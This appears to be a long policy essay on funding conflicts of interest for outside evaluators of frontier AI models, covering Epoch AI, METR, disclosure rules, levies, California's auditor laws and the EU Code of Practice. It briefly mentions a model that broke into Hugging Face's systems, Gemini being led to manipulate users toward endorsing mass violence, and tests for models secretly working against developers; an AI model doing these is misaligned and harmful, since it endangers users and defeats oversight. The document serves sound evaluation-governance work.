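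The 12 percent figure understates the pressure on the evaluator. An offended foundation can withdraw its whole grant, including the part that came from bonds or property, so 40 percent of the evaluator's budget is at risk. The calculation also doesn't measure how much money the foundation has at stake. Thirty percent of a $10 billion endowment is $3 billion, and 30 percent of a $10 million endowment is $3 million, but both produce the same 12 percent.

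A threshold based on the product of the two shares could therefore produce odd results. If a funder supplies 90 percent of an evaluator's budget and has invested 5 percent of its $100 billion endowment in the developer, the look-through share is only 4.5 percent, even though the funder has $5 billion at stake and could close the evaluator by withdrawing its money. Separate tests of how much the evaluator depends on the funder and how much the funder has invested in the developer would be better. This calculation also ignores stakes in competitors, which would give the funder a reason to welcome bad news about the developer.

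Epoch AI, a research group that measures the abilities of models from Anthropic and its competitors, is a real example. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a general grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. If Good Ventures supplied all of that money, then by the earlier range of 5 to 43 percent, between about $1.1 million and $9.8 million of it depended on Anthropic shares. But if Epoch upset Coefficient, it could lose future grants about as large as the full $22.7 million.

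### Does this leave anyone?

Almost everyone has some interest in AI companies, often through an index fund. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made up roughly a quarter of the S&P 500 index of large American companies at the end of 2025. Universities and old charitable foundations invest in the same markets, so a ban on any stake would leave evaluators with few donors or employees.

Supporters of the interest view reply that only material interests should count. Someone with $200,000 in an S&P 500 fund had about $12,000 in Alphabet at that time. If a report on Gemini lowered Alphabet's share price by 1 percent, this person would lose about $120. A former employee with $3 million in one developer's shares would lose $30,000 from a 1 percent fall. Open Philanthropy's policy similarly included individual stocks in its definition of personal investments but left out index funds.

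I think the reply answers the claim that the view reaches everyone, but large foundations remain a hard problem. The control view can rely on bylaws and voting rights, which rarely change, but a funder's stake can grow from minor to material after one funding round, even if the funder buys no shares. Outsiders often can't see the stake either, as Good Ventures' tax filing shows. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about AEF-1, which he says lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

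Before accepting a large grant, and again before testing a new company, an evaluator could still require the funder to report what share of its assets is in each developer and roughly what those holdings are worth. It could refuse the money if the stake exceeded a published limit. If a funder wouldn't answer, the evaluator could treat its stake as material. This would take much less work than investigating every small donor, and it would cover the early investors whom a ban on employees' gifts leaves out.

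## The disclosure view: manage ties instead of excluding them

People who hold the disclosure view accept that a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares has a conflict of interest. They would still let it pay for evaluations, provided that readers know about the shares and the foundation has no power over the findings. They argue mainly that skilled evaluators and willing donors are scarce and tend to have ties to AI companies. If a rule excluded everyone with such ties, fewer outsiders would examine developers' models, and careless developers would benefit most.

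Supporters of disclosure also argue that a ban gives up all of a donor's money to prevent a few specific abuses. A contract can forbid the donor from demanding changes to a report, and a grant paid in advance is hard to take back if the donor dislikes the report.

### What evaluators have to spend

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. METR's *Updates* reported $71 million for six months of 2026. Protos doubled that to get $142 million a year, which probably overstates METR's budget because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

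Developers and their affiliates could pay far more. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages $200 million a year each, almost 15 times what METR received in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's planned giving of $1 billion over a year is more than 70 times what METR received.

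Some tests are also expensive. One team of outside testers wanted to check whether a model could exploit unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, the team would have had to buy them on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A hundred would have cost between 37 and 74 percent of METR's contributions in 2024.

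Regulators rely on this small field too. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says the EU's AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce some of its safety standards and that the nonprofits helping it need money. One of them, FAR.AI, found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request made directly. Google then cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge was seeking $500,000 for FAR.AI's next evaluations, so it had a reason to stress the need, but at that price losing one mid-sized donor could plausibly prevent a useful test.

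The best evidence against the scarcity argument is that METR raised the $71 million while refusing money from AI companies and their employees. In 2024, The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists housed at TED, had already committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND (RAND 2024). However, METR is probably the best-known evaluator, and less famous ones may not be able to choose their donors. Even The Audacious Project might not pass a strict interest test, because its members include the Gates Foundation, whose endowment held billions of dollars in Microsoft shares at the time.

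### How much each definition would exclude

Epoch AI publishes the size of its larger donations, which allows a rough estimate of where its money comes from. Donations with a stated amount have totalled about $50.1 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of this, or 96 percent. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances, gave another $1.2 million.

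| Definition of developer | Estimated share of Epoch AI's listed donations excluded | Other money an evaluator would have to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training company only | None | Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
| Everyone under common control | None | The above, plus grants from the OpenAI Foundation |
| Everyone with a material interest | 2 percent, or 98 percent if Good Ventures' stake is material | The above, plus most gifts of the Anthropic founders' pledged shares |
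| No exclusion, only disclosure and safeguards | None | None |

The estimate for the interest view assumes that Good Ventures supplied all of Coefficient's money and that Tallinn still has a material stake in Anthropic. The result depends almost entirely on whether Good Ventures' stake also counts as material, and the public evidence is too vague to settle that. If it does, Epoch AI would have been left with less than $1 million across more than four years, and if it doesn't, Epoch AI would have lost very little.

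METR doesn't publish amounts, so the same calculation isn't possible. Of the 17 supporters or groups of supporters it names, at least three reportedly have links to investments in Anthropic or Google: Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the donors from Jane Street. METR would probably survive a strict interest rule, but Epoch AI might have to close. Under the control view, both would keep most of their current funding but couldn't accept some of the largest grants they might be offered in future.

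### Safeguards in place of a ban

Grant-makers have long managed conflicts among their own staff without banning them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, required each grant investigator to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team identified the material conflicts and decided what each required. An investigator might have to tell the people approving the grant about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer, or withdraw.

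The lawyers also considered whether a suitable alternative reviewer was available. This is practical, but a conflict could then be treated more leniently when the investigator was the only expert, which is also when colleagues would have the most trouble noticing a biased judgement.

The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy set more precise thresholds. Fund members had to disclose a close friendship with an applicant, defined as roughly four hours together a month. They also had to disclose any past collaboration that had involved at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work. Neither tie required recusal. The draft's author argued that only one or two members usually knew enough to judge an application, and that those members were the most likely to know the applicant. A critic replied that a recused member could still give the others information and leave the vote to them. In the author's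 experience, however, people who recuse themselves stop arguing for a project, so good projects lose their best advocate.

Both policies deal mainly with the ties of individual employees, and recusal is much less useful when the institution itself has the conflict. If a foundation owns shares in Anthropic, every reviewer it employs works for a shareholder, so replacing one employee with another doesn't solve the problem. The foundation could instead hand the decision to outsiders.

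A cap on how much of an evaluator's income may come from one source sounds milder than a ban, but in a small field it can be almost as severe. Epoch AI's other listed donors gave about $2.2 million. Under a 15 percent cap, the most that Coefficient could have given, in millions of dollars, is the x that satisfies

x = 0.15 × (x + 2.2)

which is about 0.39. Coefficient would have had to cut its $47.8 million to $390,000. A cap would have to start high and fall as the evaluator found other donors.

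Publication rules may protect a report more directly. Reuters described three levels of access that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. At the first, where SecureBio works, evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the other two, they don't, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is at the third level, with access much like an employee's. It takes no money from Anthropic but still has to accept redactions, so refusing a developer's money doesn't stop the developer from controlling information. An evaluator that took a fee but could publish everything might be freer in this respect than an unpaid one that needed approval.

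Payment in advance protects an evaluator only until it starts thinking about renewal. A grant that both sides agree never to renew avoids this problem, but the evaluator has to find a new donor each time.

### What FrontierMath's readers were missing

The dispute over FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, shows how much a disclosure has to include. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI held back those 50 solutions so that it could test models on answers no developer had seen. Epoch AI can test any company's model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

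This gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. But a company can still learn a lot by using problems to compare versions of a model during development.

Epoch AI asked for permission to name its sponsor before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't get it until shortly before the o3 announcement in December. It then disclosed the partnership, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them. Fortune (2025) reported that these facts came out after a contractor complained online that the contributing mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's role, and that Besiroglu apologised. The agreement had never prevented Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know this.

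Supporters of disclosure can fairly blame the secrecy for most of the damage. If Epoch AI had described the arrangement in November, readers could have treated the o3 score with more caution, and mathematicians who didn't want to help OpenAI could have declined. But Epoch AI kept quiet partly because its contract let the funder require it to. A promise to disclose therefore does little unless the evaluator also refuses contracts that let the funder control what it discloses.

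Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. Its funding page now lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. The page gives amounts for donations but not for this work, so outsiders can't calculate what share of Epoch AI's income comes from any one developer. Epoch AI also says there that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, but it doesn't name the companies.

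### When somebody else chooses the grantee

A developer's money can also reach people the developer didn't choose. OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for The Alignment Project made up 21 percent of a £27 million fund. The UK AI Security Institute chose the recipients, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the process. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received money.

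OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would pay for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. If so, OpenAI joined too late to shape the pool of candidates. The average project received £450,000, so OpenAI's grant was enough for about 12 of the 60. Nobody can say which 12, and researchers who don't know whether OpenAI paid for their work have less reason to feel grateful to it.

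The separation isn't complete, because the expert advisers who guide the project's research focus include Zico Kolter of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Nothing suggests that Kolter chose any grantee, and if he were ever asked to, recusal would deal with the tie. The institute also has its own reason to stay on good terms with developers, because they provide the "priority access to top models" that it advertises in *The Alignment Project*.

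The same page says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. That weakens grantees' incentive to please OpenAI, because they will probably have no second round to apply for.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began with a similar separation but no longer has it. The Meridian Institute initially ran the fund independently, and an advisory committee that included experts from AI companies was to support its work, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money itself since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

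Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 grantees, with more than $5 million in funding between them. They included SecureBio, FAR.AI, Apollo Research and Faculty, which now leads Accenture's work inside Anthropic. Apollo's policy rules out grants from organisations it evaluates, so accepting this grant is consistent with that policy only if money from a fund that developers helped to finance counts differently from a direct grant. That distinction was easier to defend while Meridian ran the fund.

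Funders can also influence research through the topics an intermediary supports. In its first round, the AI Safety Fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. There may have been a practical reason, since outsiders can rarely access unreleased models. But the restriction excluded the kind of model that later broke into Hugging Face's systems, and independent reviewers could not have corrected that exclusion.

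A developer's money should probably count as industry money when the developer's representatives run the intermediary or when the developer can decide whether a particular grantee's support continues. When an independent body chooses the grantees and the developer supplies a minority of the money, disclosure seems enough for research that doesn't assess the developer. By this test, a grant from The Alignment Project would be acceptable with disclosure, while one from the AI Safety Fund today would count as industry money. An evaluator should check again at each renewal, because the answer can change without any action by the grantee, as it did when Meridian closed.

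### Free models and computing credits

Developers often provide support in kind (goods or services instead of money), which a conflict policy that covered only cash would miss. Anthropic's C$10 million commitment to Canadian research is largely in credits for using Claude, with $1 million for each institution, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. Anthropic told BetaKit that it would not control the research or its findings. It has also extended free credits to organizations that fund science, as it announced in *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026).

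Suppose an evaluator has $10 million in donations and uses $3 million of free credits from one developer. Its accounts might show no company money, but the developer supplies about 23 percent of its resources, which would exceed a 15 percent cap. The credits may cost the developer much less than their list price, but the pressure on the evaluator depends on what it would have to pay to replace them.

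METR calls its free tokens "significant" but gives no dollar value. If it published one, readers could compare the tokens with its largest donations. Evaluators could also pay for ordinary model use themselves. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, and similar grants could replace most credits for general research, though not access to unreleased models.

### Grants that buy credibility

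Some critics think disclosed company grants can still do harm. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) compared these grants with those of the US National Institute of Mental Health, whose median research grant in 2024 was $642,918. The full $2 million would pay for about three projects of that size.

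Matias and Epps argue that underfunded studies produce inconclusive results, which a company can then use to claim that the science is uncertain. The statistics support part of this. If a study's cost is proportional to its number of participants, a sixth of the money pays for a sixth of the participants. The margin of error is then about 2.4 times (√6) as wide, so the study will miss harms that a properly funded one would detect. But Matias and Epps go too far in calling inconclusive results inevitable, because some questions need little money. For example, Anthropic's 2025 grants for research on AI and the economy were worth up to $50,000 each, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (2025). That could be enough for an economist working with existing data.

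Their other objection is harder for the disclosure view to answer. In their research, grieving families who blamed technology companies refused to talk to scientists who took those companies' money. Disclosure makes this worse, since the families refused because they knew about the funding. Evaluators could face a similar problem if whistleblowers avoid an organisation that a developer supports, and no safeguard on the final report would recover what those people might have said.

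Matias and Epps still want AI firms to pay for research, and they call on them to commit 3 to 5 percent of their research budgets to independent safety science. For a company with a research budget of $10 billion, that would be $300 million to $500 million a year. They also want OpenAI to share data on how people use its products.

### Levies and public money

Koivula and Tlaie propose a way for developers to fund assessments without choosing their own assessors. Frontier companies would pay perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each in 2025, into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate to a different company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

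They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund, and they cited Meridian's independent management as a precedent, though Meridian had announced its closure a month earlier. A new fund would need to prevent the companies from replacing its administrator with their own association if the administrator closed.

A voluntary fund would also leave companies free to withdraw. If four companies paid $30 million each and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income, and assessors would know that when they wrote the next report. A mandatory levy would remove this threat. It would also make the definition of a developer less important for funding, because paying would no longer give anyone influence. The law could follow the narrow view and charge only the companies that train models, not their foundations. Assessors' shares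 and job prospects would still need separate rules.

Public money has the same advantage if a legislature commits it for several years. METR already earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office, and the UK government supports alignment research through its AI Security Institute. But governments have their own interests in AI companies because they champion investors, buy the companies' products and compete with other countries. An annual budget can also disappear after an election. The AI Security Institute took £5.6 million from OpenAI, which suggests that public funders also find it hard to do without the industry's money.

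Anthropic thinks that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, CNBC reported, but for now it pays Accenture directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). METR and other nonprofits plan to try parts of embedded evaluation with their own money, which they can do only while their donors will fund it.

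## Should evaluators face a stricter line than funders?

People disagree about whether the same definition of "AI developer" should apply to evaluators and their funders. METR, for example, relies on donors to fund sending its staff into AI companies, and then decides what to tell the public about the staff's findings. A tie to one of those companies could distort either the donors' funding decisions or METR's reporting.

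Readers rely directly on what an evaluator reports. If METR concludes that a training run at OpenAI produced no dangerous behaviour, regulators and customers mostly have to trust that conclusion, because they can't inspect the run themselves. A funder influences which questions researchers ask and which organisations can still pay their staff next year, but it doesn't report findings of its own.

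### One definition or two

People who want a stricter rule for evaluators argue that readers often can't get a second opinion on an evaluator's findings. METR has many donors, so if one avoided an awkward question, another could fund work on it. But in October 2026 METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. If a conflict had softened METR's report, no other outsider would have seen enough to correct it. On this argument, the OpenAI Foundation should count as a developer when it offers an evaluator money, but one of its directors could still sit on the board of a research fund.

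The argument for being at least as strict with funders is that they influence which reports get written. Suppose ten honest evaluators test AI models, and five of them would call a certain borderline result dangerous. A funder with a stake in the developer renews its grants to four of the lenient five and two of the strict five. The share of funded evaluators who would call the result dangerous falls from a half to a third. No evaluator has changed its mind or toned down a report, so applying a rule to evaluators would reveal nothing wrong. The funder may not have intended this either, since it might sincerely believe that the strict evaluators exaggerate.

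The harms raised in both arguments are real, but using two definitions causes trouble when funders give money to evaluators. A pooled fund using the narrow definition could accept $10 million from the OpenAI Foundation and pass it to an evaluator using a broad one. The evaluator would then have to investigate the fund's donors or, in effect, accept the fund's definition.

It seems better to use one definition for both groups and vary the consequences. The rules could require an evaluator to refuse the foundation's money but let a research fund accept it if the fund disclosed the gift and kept the foundation's directors out of decisions about grants to anyone assessing OpenAI. So far, lawmakers and companies have written rules almost entirely for evaluators, and most of those rules don't say whether a developer's affiliates count.

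### California's rules for AI auditors

California was the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813 lets the agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", a voluntary credential in addition to registration.

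Neither act requires a developer to have an audit. But if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers therefore have a legal reason to want a clean report.

SB 813 is fairly lenient about money. A designated organisation may accept payment from the party it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as no payment depends on the results. It must have "no operational or management dependence" on that party or its affiliates. The act deals with financial dependence separately, by asking organisations to manage conflicts and ensure that financial relationships don't affect their judgement. An organisation that earned most of its income from one developer would not fail automatically. However, the agency only has to consider these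 criteria when it writes the actual requirements, so it could be stricter.

According to the text of AB 1405 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not conduct an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest by itself. Auditors also can't review systems they helped build, which would stop a firm from fixing a developer's safeguards and then certifying them.

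The act's staff rules are weaker than in earlier drafts. An auditor can't assign someone who worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months if that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. Staff can't seek or discuss a job with the company while working on the audit. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months afterward. Under the final text, the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during an assessment could not have done so during an official audit, but could have begun the talks the day after it ended.

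The acts gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until January 2029 to open the auditor registry. On September 18, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) moved these deadlines to May 1 and December 1, 2027, respectively. It did not change the date from which unregistered auditors must stop work, January 1, 2029.

The order also called for the agency to recommend, by November 16, 2026, whether to require every large frontier developer to host a designated verification organisation on site. If California did that, SB 813's loosely worded criteria would help determine who could inspect companies such as OpenAI.

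### Is the foundation part of the "auditee"?

AB 1405 does not define "auditee" or mention affiliates. These omissions matter most for the staff rules. Someone who spent the past year choosing grants at the OpenAI Foundation could apparently join an audit of OpenAI immediately, because the foundation is a separate legal entity and not obviously the auditee.

The act's general prohibition is broader, because it isn't limited to interests involving particular parties. A grant from the foundation, shares in a competitor or a loan from a director's brother could each count if it would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. The agency can therefore cover affiliates without deciding what "auditee" means. But before accepting a grant, an auditor has to guess how the agency will judge it.

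SB 813 mentions affiliates only in the clause about operational and management dependence. Courts often presume that when legislators include a word in one clause and omit it from another, they did so on purpose. On that reading, "the party being assessed" means the company alone everywhere else in the act. The act doesn't define "affiliates", though the agency could use SB 53's definition, which covers the foundation.

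AB 1405 counts licensed accountants as meeting its independence standards if they follow their profession's own rules, which address affiliates in far more detail than the bill does. An accounting firm and a nonprofit such as METR could therefore audit the same developer under different definitions of who the client is.

These independence rules apply only to a "covered" audit, which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether OpenAI follows the safety framework it has to publish under SB 53 would presumably qualify, but a study of whether a new model behaves deceptively might not. The version of SB 813 that a California State Assembly committee analysed also covered assessments under an "advanced safety standard", but the legislature later dropped that wording. Some of the most important work on frontier models may therefore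 fall outside the state's rules.

### Rules in Europe and among evaluators

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

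The Code treats evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates, and reach their conclusions free of its control. California's wording is very similar but omits "financial", which makes the European test stricter about money.

The European test also has a gap, because it covers companies below the developer but not the parent above it. In accounting, an associate is usually a company that an investor can influence but not control, so the foundation that controls OpenAI is not an associate of OpenAI. Read literally, the test could therefore let an evaluator get all its funding from the foundation.

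Closing the gap has a drawback. Developers who can't find a qualifying evaluator are exempt, and each additional tie that disqualifies evaluators makes it more likely that a developer will search honestly and find none. That is a reason to give evaluators time to replace a donor, but hardly a reason to treat the parent company as unaffiliated.

The evaluators' standard, AEF-1, relies heavily on a checklist about relationships with the developer, so Joseph Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors' undisclosed stakes applies to the foundation too. An evaluator that considered the foundation part of OpenAI would disclose the grant as developer money, but one that considered it an ordinary charity might not mention OpenAI.

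### METR's desks at Anthropic

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but until autumn 2026 this did not give it full control over what it published. At the top of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. OpenAI's power over the post came from the confidentiality agreement that gave METR access to sensitive information.

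METR's later agreement with Anthropic is much better on this point. Reuters reported that since October, six METR employees have had desks, company laptops and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions it thinks go too far, without revealing the missing text.

The six METR evaluators at Anthropic still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak because its evaluators may also work for other companies, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

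Clubic also reports that Anthropic's conditions for such evaluators are expertise, deep access, freedom to publish and independence, which means having no shares in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR easily meets the financial condition. The operational condition is harder to assess because METR uses Anthropic's systems and free tokens, and nobody could do this job without relying on the company for access. The condition presumably means that an evaluator should be able to keep operating if Anthropic cuts it off.

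A test of financial dependence works badly for very large evaluators. Anthropic expects to invest roughly $200 million a year in evaluation. Even if Accenture received all of it, that would be about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. Accenture would pass the test, but it would lose business if a damning report discouraged its clients from using Anthropic's tools. A small nonprofit that took 20 percent of its budget from Anthropic would fail, although it might have less to gain from Anthropic's success.

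An evaluator that hopes to move up Anthropic's three levels of access has a reason to be easy to work with, even if no money changes hands. SecureBio, for example, is now at the first level. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

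OpenAI's agreements came under the accord on "super intelligence" that the White House released on September 29 alongside an executive order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to promote cooperation with AI companies rather than regulation. OpenAI said its part of the accord was to agree to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is much less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had offered earlier that month.

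OpenAI announced the agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary considerably, and the blogger thezvi collected many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
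| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't share results about internal-only models with the public |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and a second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027.

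The four aren't all funded the same way. METR does the work unpaid, while Apollo's general policy is to charge a market price. OpenAI said in 2025 that it never makes payment for outside testing depend on the results, and California has the same rule. thezvi thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since Goodfire will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. If Goodfire later conducted a covered audit of the same models in California, it could break AB 1405's rule against reviewing one's own work.

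OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but a possible takeover is a bigger financial tie than almost any grant, and a policy that covered only donations would miss it.

Critics of the agreements have said more about access and scope than about money. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's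 promise. One of them had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so California's rules for covered audits would probably apply to few of them, if any.

OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request an official statement about something they learned informally. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm a point. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

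Time is another constraint. Mother Jones reported that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total and had to hand much of its analysis to AI agents that it considered less reliable than people. No definition of "AI developer" would have given the team more time. But when the developer chooses the assessors and limits what they see, readers have even more reason to want the assessors' income to come from someone else.

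### A third of the budget

Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $30 million receives $10 million of it each year from the OpenAI Foundation while assessing OpenAI's models. The foundation attaches no conditions, and the evaluator publishes whatever it finds. This is how the existing rules would treat the grant:

| Rule | Would it allow the grant? | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Probably, with safeguards | Whether heavy reliance on an affiliate's money amounts to operational dependence |
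| AB 1405 | Probably not, for a covered audit | Whether the assessment is a covered audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if read literally | Whether a parent's money counts as the developer's |
| AEF-1 | Probably | Whether the evaluator must describe the foundation's tie to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's conditions, if OpenAI adopted them | Not if the foundation counts as OpenAI | Whether it does |

SB 813 comes close to settling the case, because the foundation is almost certainly an affiliate and an evaluator that lost a third of its budget would have to lay off staff or cancel projects. That sounds like operational dependence, but the act covers financial relationships in a separate clause, so "operational" more naturally refers to things like staff, offices and computer systems. A designated organisation would at least have to tell the agency and the legislature about funding changes that bear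 on its independence. Its first report would come no sooner than 12 months after designation, and by then it could have published several assessments of OpenAI.

AB 1405 gives the clearest answer. A grant that makes up a third of the evaluator's budget is more than twice the highest benchmark from other kinds of auditing, so a reasonable person would surely worry about it. The exception for audit fees wouldn't apply, because the grant pays for the evaluator's general work. But it could apply if OpenAI itself paid $10 million for the audit, provided the price was reasonable.

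There is some reason to be stricter about a charity's grant than about the company's own fee, because a fixed fee puts less pressure on an evaluator than a grant it hopes to renew. But a developer that hired the same auditor every year would have much the same influence as a donor, and AB 1405's exception is only that a fee doesn't count "by itself". The agency would do well to use that phrase to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer and its affiliates together, which would treat the fee and the grant alike.

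The White House accord doesn't help with this case, since it leaves open who should pay for the assessments. An evaluator in this position would therefore get different answers under Californian law, European commitments and a private contract, even though it would have the same reason to please OpenAI under all three.

### What binds the funder

All these rules would apply to the evaluator. If the evaluator had to refuse the $10 million, the OpenAI Foundation could offer the money to another group whose rules allowed it to accept, and neither California act would restrict the offer.

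US charity law deals mainly with insiders who enrich themselves. Private foundations, such as Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures, face tighter limits on dealings with their donors and managers than public charities like the OpenAI Foundation do. Charities report on their annual tax return whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, but the return does not require them to have one. A grant to METR would not pay any insider, so it would raise no obvious problem under these rules, even if all the directors who approved it also governed OpenAI.

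Grant-makers' voluntary policies often don't cover the problem either. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft dealt mainly with its members' ties to applicants. Altman might have no personal or financial tie to anyone at METR and still have a serious conflict over its grant, because METR would be assessing the company he runs. A funder's policy should therefore cover what the applicant plans to study as well as who the applicant is.

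The obvious rule would make directors who govern a developer stand aside from decisions on grants to any organisation that assesses it. This would be easy at a foundation that shares one or two directors with the developer, but it could leave as few as two directors to decide at the OpenAI Foundation. One of them would be Zico Kolter. If METR found that OpenAI should have delayed a model, it would also be criticising his safety committee.

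The foundation would probably have to give the decision to outsiders. It could commit a fixed sum for several years to a panel whose members it could not replace, and let them choose who assessed OpenAI and whether to renew the grants. This would also reduce the selection problem, because the foundation could no longer drop evaluators it considered too strict. The foundation could still decide how much to give the panel when the money ran out, so evaluators would have some reason to worry about its opinion of them, though much less than if its directors chose each grant.

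## Does money from affiliated bodies bias the work it pays for?

Rules about evaluators' income assume that money affects what evaluators report. There is good evidence that a company's own payments do, but much less about money from a legally separate but affiliated body, such as a foundation that controls the company. A supporter of the narrow view can accept that OpenAI's payments would bias METR and still deny that the OpenAI Foundation's would. Evidence about affiliated money therefore matters most for choosing between the narrow and control views.

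### When the manufacturer pays for the trial

Medicine has the most data, because companies pay for many of the trials of their own products and the published papers usually name the sponsor. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), which combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

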